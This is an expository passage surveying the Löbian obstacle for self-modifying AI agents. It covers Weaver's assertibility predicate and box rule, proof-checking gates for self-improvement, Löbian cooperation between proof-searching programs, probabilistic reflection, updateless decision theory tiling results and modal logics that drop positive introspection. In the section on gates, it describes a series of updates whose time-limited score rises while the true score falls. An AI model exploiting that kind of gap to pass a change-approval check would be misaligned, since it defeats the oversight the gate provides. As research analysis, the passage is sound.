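It would be disastrous to let the agent ignore provability predicates, so that a sentence permits whatever it would permit with every □ removed. PA proves that if it proves Con(PA), then it proves 0 = 1. Without the provability predicates, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to ¬Con(PA).

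### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own solution adds a predicate As to the theory, where As(φ) means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. A justification in this sense does not have to be a proof in a particular formal system. As may apply to sentences that contain As. Its main axioms are:

- φ → As(φ)
- As(φ → ψ) → (As(φ) → As(ψ))
- As(φ ∨ ψ) holds if and only if As(φ) or As(ψ) holds, and similarly for "and".
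- As(∀x φ(x)) holds if and only if As(φ(ẋ)) holds for every x.

Weaver leaves out the converse of the first axiom, As(φ) → φ. He considers it circular, because accepting it would mean accepting every justification at once, including those that rely on this same principle. For similar reasons, he does not assume that As(φ) either holds or fails to hold, so the logic for As is intuitionistic and lacks the law of excluded middle.

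These omissions prevent a liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to ¬As(L). If L holds, then As(L) holds by the first axiom and ¬As(L) holds by the definition of L, so L is refutable. The argument stops at ¬L because As(L) → L is not available. With it, one could derive ¬As(L), which is equivalent to L, and reach a contradiction.

Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, and let S⁺ be S with the predicate As, the axioms for As, and one further axiom stating that all these axioms are assertible. S⁺ proves, by induction on the lines of a proof, that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible. It also proves that Con(S⁺) is assertible, though it does not prove Con(S⁺).

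Weaver then adds a "box rule" to the agent's design, which lets the agent do anything based on As(φ) that it may do based on φ. This handles all four problems. From □φ, where □ now refers to proofs in S⁺, the agent derives As(φ). If every instance of φ(x) is provable, every instance is assertible, and so is ∀x φ(x). From φ ∨ □φ, the agent derives As(φ), since it follows from either disjunct.

The solution works because the designer has changed the rule for acting. The agent still cannot prove φ from As(φ), and S⁺ proves no arithmetical sentence that S does not prove, because its axioms also hold if one takes every sentence to be assertible. The box rule is safe because of a theorem about S⁺: if S is sound, then S⁺ never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. Consistency would not be enough. If S is the theory U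 = PA + ¬Con(PA), then S⁺ proves As(0 = 1) and that every sentence is assertible, so the box rule would allow the agent to do anything.

Successors that act on their own are harder for Weaver's system to handle, because the first agent has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. One solution is to let the successor only prove theorems, which reduces the problem to naturalistic trust. For successors that do act, Weaver introduces an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent must prove that its action makes it assertible, κ₁ times over, that the goal is achieved. The second must prove the same with κ₂, which is one smaller, and the first agent makes up the difference by proving that whatever the second one proves is assertible.

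No ordinary numbers satisfy all the κ axioms, because such numbers would form an infinite descending sequence. But every finite set of the axioms is satisfiable, so the theory is consistent. Weaver assumes without proof that the earlier theorems carry over to this setting. He admits that his solution is nonstandard. He thinks the repairs of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are nonstandard too, and he doubts that the problem as they posed it has a standard solution.

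### Checking proofs as they arrive

Selector proofs suggest another approach. Given a proof of φ, PA can verify the proof and then prove φ by explicit reflection. So a successor could give the first agent its proof before every action, and the first agent could check it. If the successor also came with a selector, a program that writes the required proof for each case, the first agent could run the selector and check its output.

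This solves naturalistic trust by brute force, but it does not help an agent that must decide once, in advance, whether to let a successor act unsupervised. The agent then knows only that the successor will have a proof. To conclude that every later action is good, it would have to infer "every instance holds" from "each instance has a proof". A selector proof supports this inference only if it is compact, meaning that all the selected proofs use some fixed finite part of the theory. Reflective trust also remains unsolved, because the agent cannot check a proof that is too long to write out.

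Keeping a checker in place has a different limitation. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change to an agent. They prove that no gate accepts every real improvement and nothing else. In their example, a program is better than the current one if it outputs 1 on a certain input. A candidate can run the gate on itself, then output 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. So the gate either accepts a change that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. Adding randomness to the gate does not help.

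A gate that requires a proof in a sound theory never accepts a bad change, but it rejects some good ones. This limit holds even for an outside judge who trusts the theory completely, so it is separate from the Löbian obstacle.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can find every improvement in a finite list if it evaluates programs only by their behaviour within a fixed time. But they construct a series of updates in which this time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls.

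Developers of self-improving systems have mostly relied on evidence weaker than proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, published in 2007, was a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed recent systems based on language models and found that developers had replaced such proofs with statistical estimates and tests on external benchmarks.

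### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that need □φ → φ as an extra assumption. But if a program's design makes this implication provable, the theorem helps the program by guaranteeing that φ is provable too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. The program DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") looks for a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

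Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit k on proof length is large enough. Let φ be the sentence "both copies cooperate". If there is a proof of φ within the limit, both copies find it and cooperate, so φ is true. This implication follows from the program itself and requires no trust in the theory. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, then shows that such a proof exists for every large enough k.

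Critch assumed that the theory can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to that of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound on the second proof's length is enough.

### Agents that reason by probability

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that demand certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning.

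Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that an agent can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities so that whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. For example, let λ be equivalent to "the probability of λ is less than 1/2". If the probability were less than 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of λ. If it were greater, the agent would be certain that λ is false. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. This causes no contradiction, because the agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin but not exactly.

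Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues prove several tiling results for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose someone who can predict your choices flips a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $10. On tails, they pay you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. An agent that reconsiders after every observation would refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to modify itself into one that pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no such reason to modify itself.

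In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume the world is "fair", meaning that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it comes to do it. The agent then never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification is equally good. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice and so has no later decisions to trust.

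In the earlier version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose the agent must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red. An agent with this problem would gain by modifying itself. Assuming that the agent has no coordination problems is enough to prove a second theorem, but then, as Demski and colleagues put it, the agent trusts itself because of an unjustifiable assumption that its decisions are good.

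Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing oneself to take a later action is worth the same as only pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
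- **Faith in joint argmax.** Suppose the agent knows only that its later action will be the one that belongs to the best pair of present and later actions. It then expects at least as much as it would if it knew which action that was.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will do.

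The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action:

1. By fairness, the self-modification is worth as much as a certain pair of ordinary actions, one now and one later.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best present action, given that the later action will be the one from the best pair.
4. By action coordination, that later action is the one UDT 1.0 selects.
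5. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so this condition adds nothing. The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best present action alone.

This result satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent does not predict its later action. But the proof depends mainly on step 3. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption behind that step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also point out that the proof requires an agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations, and the framework of Christiano and his co-authors, which could handle this, is not computable in practice. The theorem replaces trust in T with the agent's trust in its own estimates, which is a weaker requirement than soundness, but the agent does not have to justify that trust.

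A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's faith to be wrong by some amount ε and shows that a self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error shrinks to zero under further assumptions, including one about how its decisions depend on each other. A small average error gives weak protection, since the agent might make an irreversible change in a round when its error is large. Demski and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a learning agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change within any finite time.

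Another proposal is to use mathematical arguments that support a conclusion without proving it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability, which further arguments may change. For example, treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent such an estimator from trusting its own estimates. However, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met even their basic requirements, so the proposal did not yet provide an agent.

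### Giving up a derivability condition

The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2 and D3, so an agent might avoid the theorem if its beliefs violated one of them. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines this option using the modal logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. In these logics, D3 corresponds to "positive introspection", the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has positive introspection and the axiom that whatever one knows is true. If the language also contains the self-referential sentences used in the proof of Löb's theorem, an S5 agent knows every sentence. The usual logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way, because it has the axiom that agents never believe contradictions.

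Ahrenbach drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. In the resulting logic, Löb's theorem no longer follows, but agents still believe no contradictions, and what they know is still true. Agents believe φ only if they consider it possible that they know φ.

This does not go far enough for knowledge. Halbach's short proof that no consistent theory proves all of its own local reflection schema uses only D1, and it also works for knowledge. "I do not know this sentence" replaces Gödel's sentence, the axiom that whatever one knows is true replaces the schema, and the rule for inferring "I know φ" from any theorem φ replaces D1. Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge is therefore inconsistent once its language contains the self-referential sentence, even though one cannot derive Löb's theorem in it. Since he insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow such sentences, he would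 also have to give up the truth axiom or the rule.

Belief is easier to handle, because Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, and PA proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it. An agent that uses this predicate for its beliefs can reason about self-referential sentences and still hold that its beliefs are consistent. But it must then describe its beliefs through a list of axioms that leaves out anything that would make them inconsistent. If it instead describes them as whatever a search through proofs in T will find, D3 is a theorem about that search, so the agent cannot drop D3.
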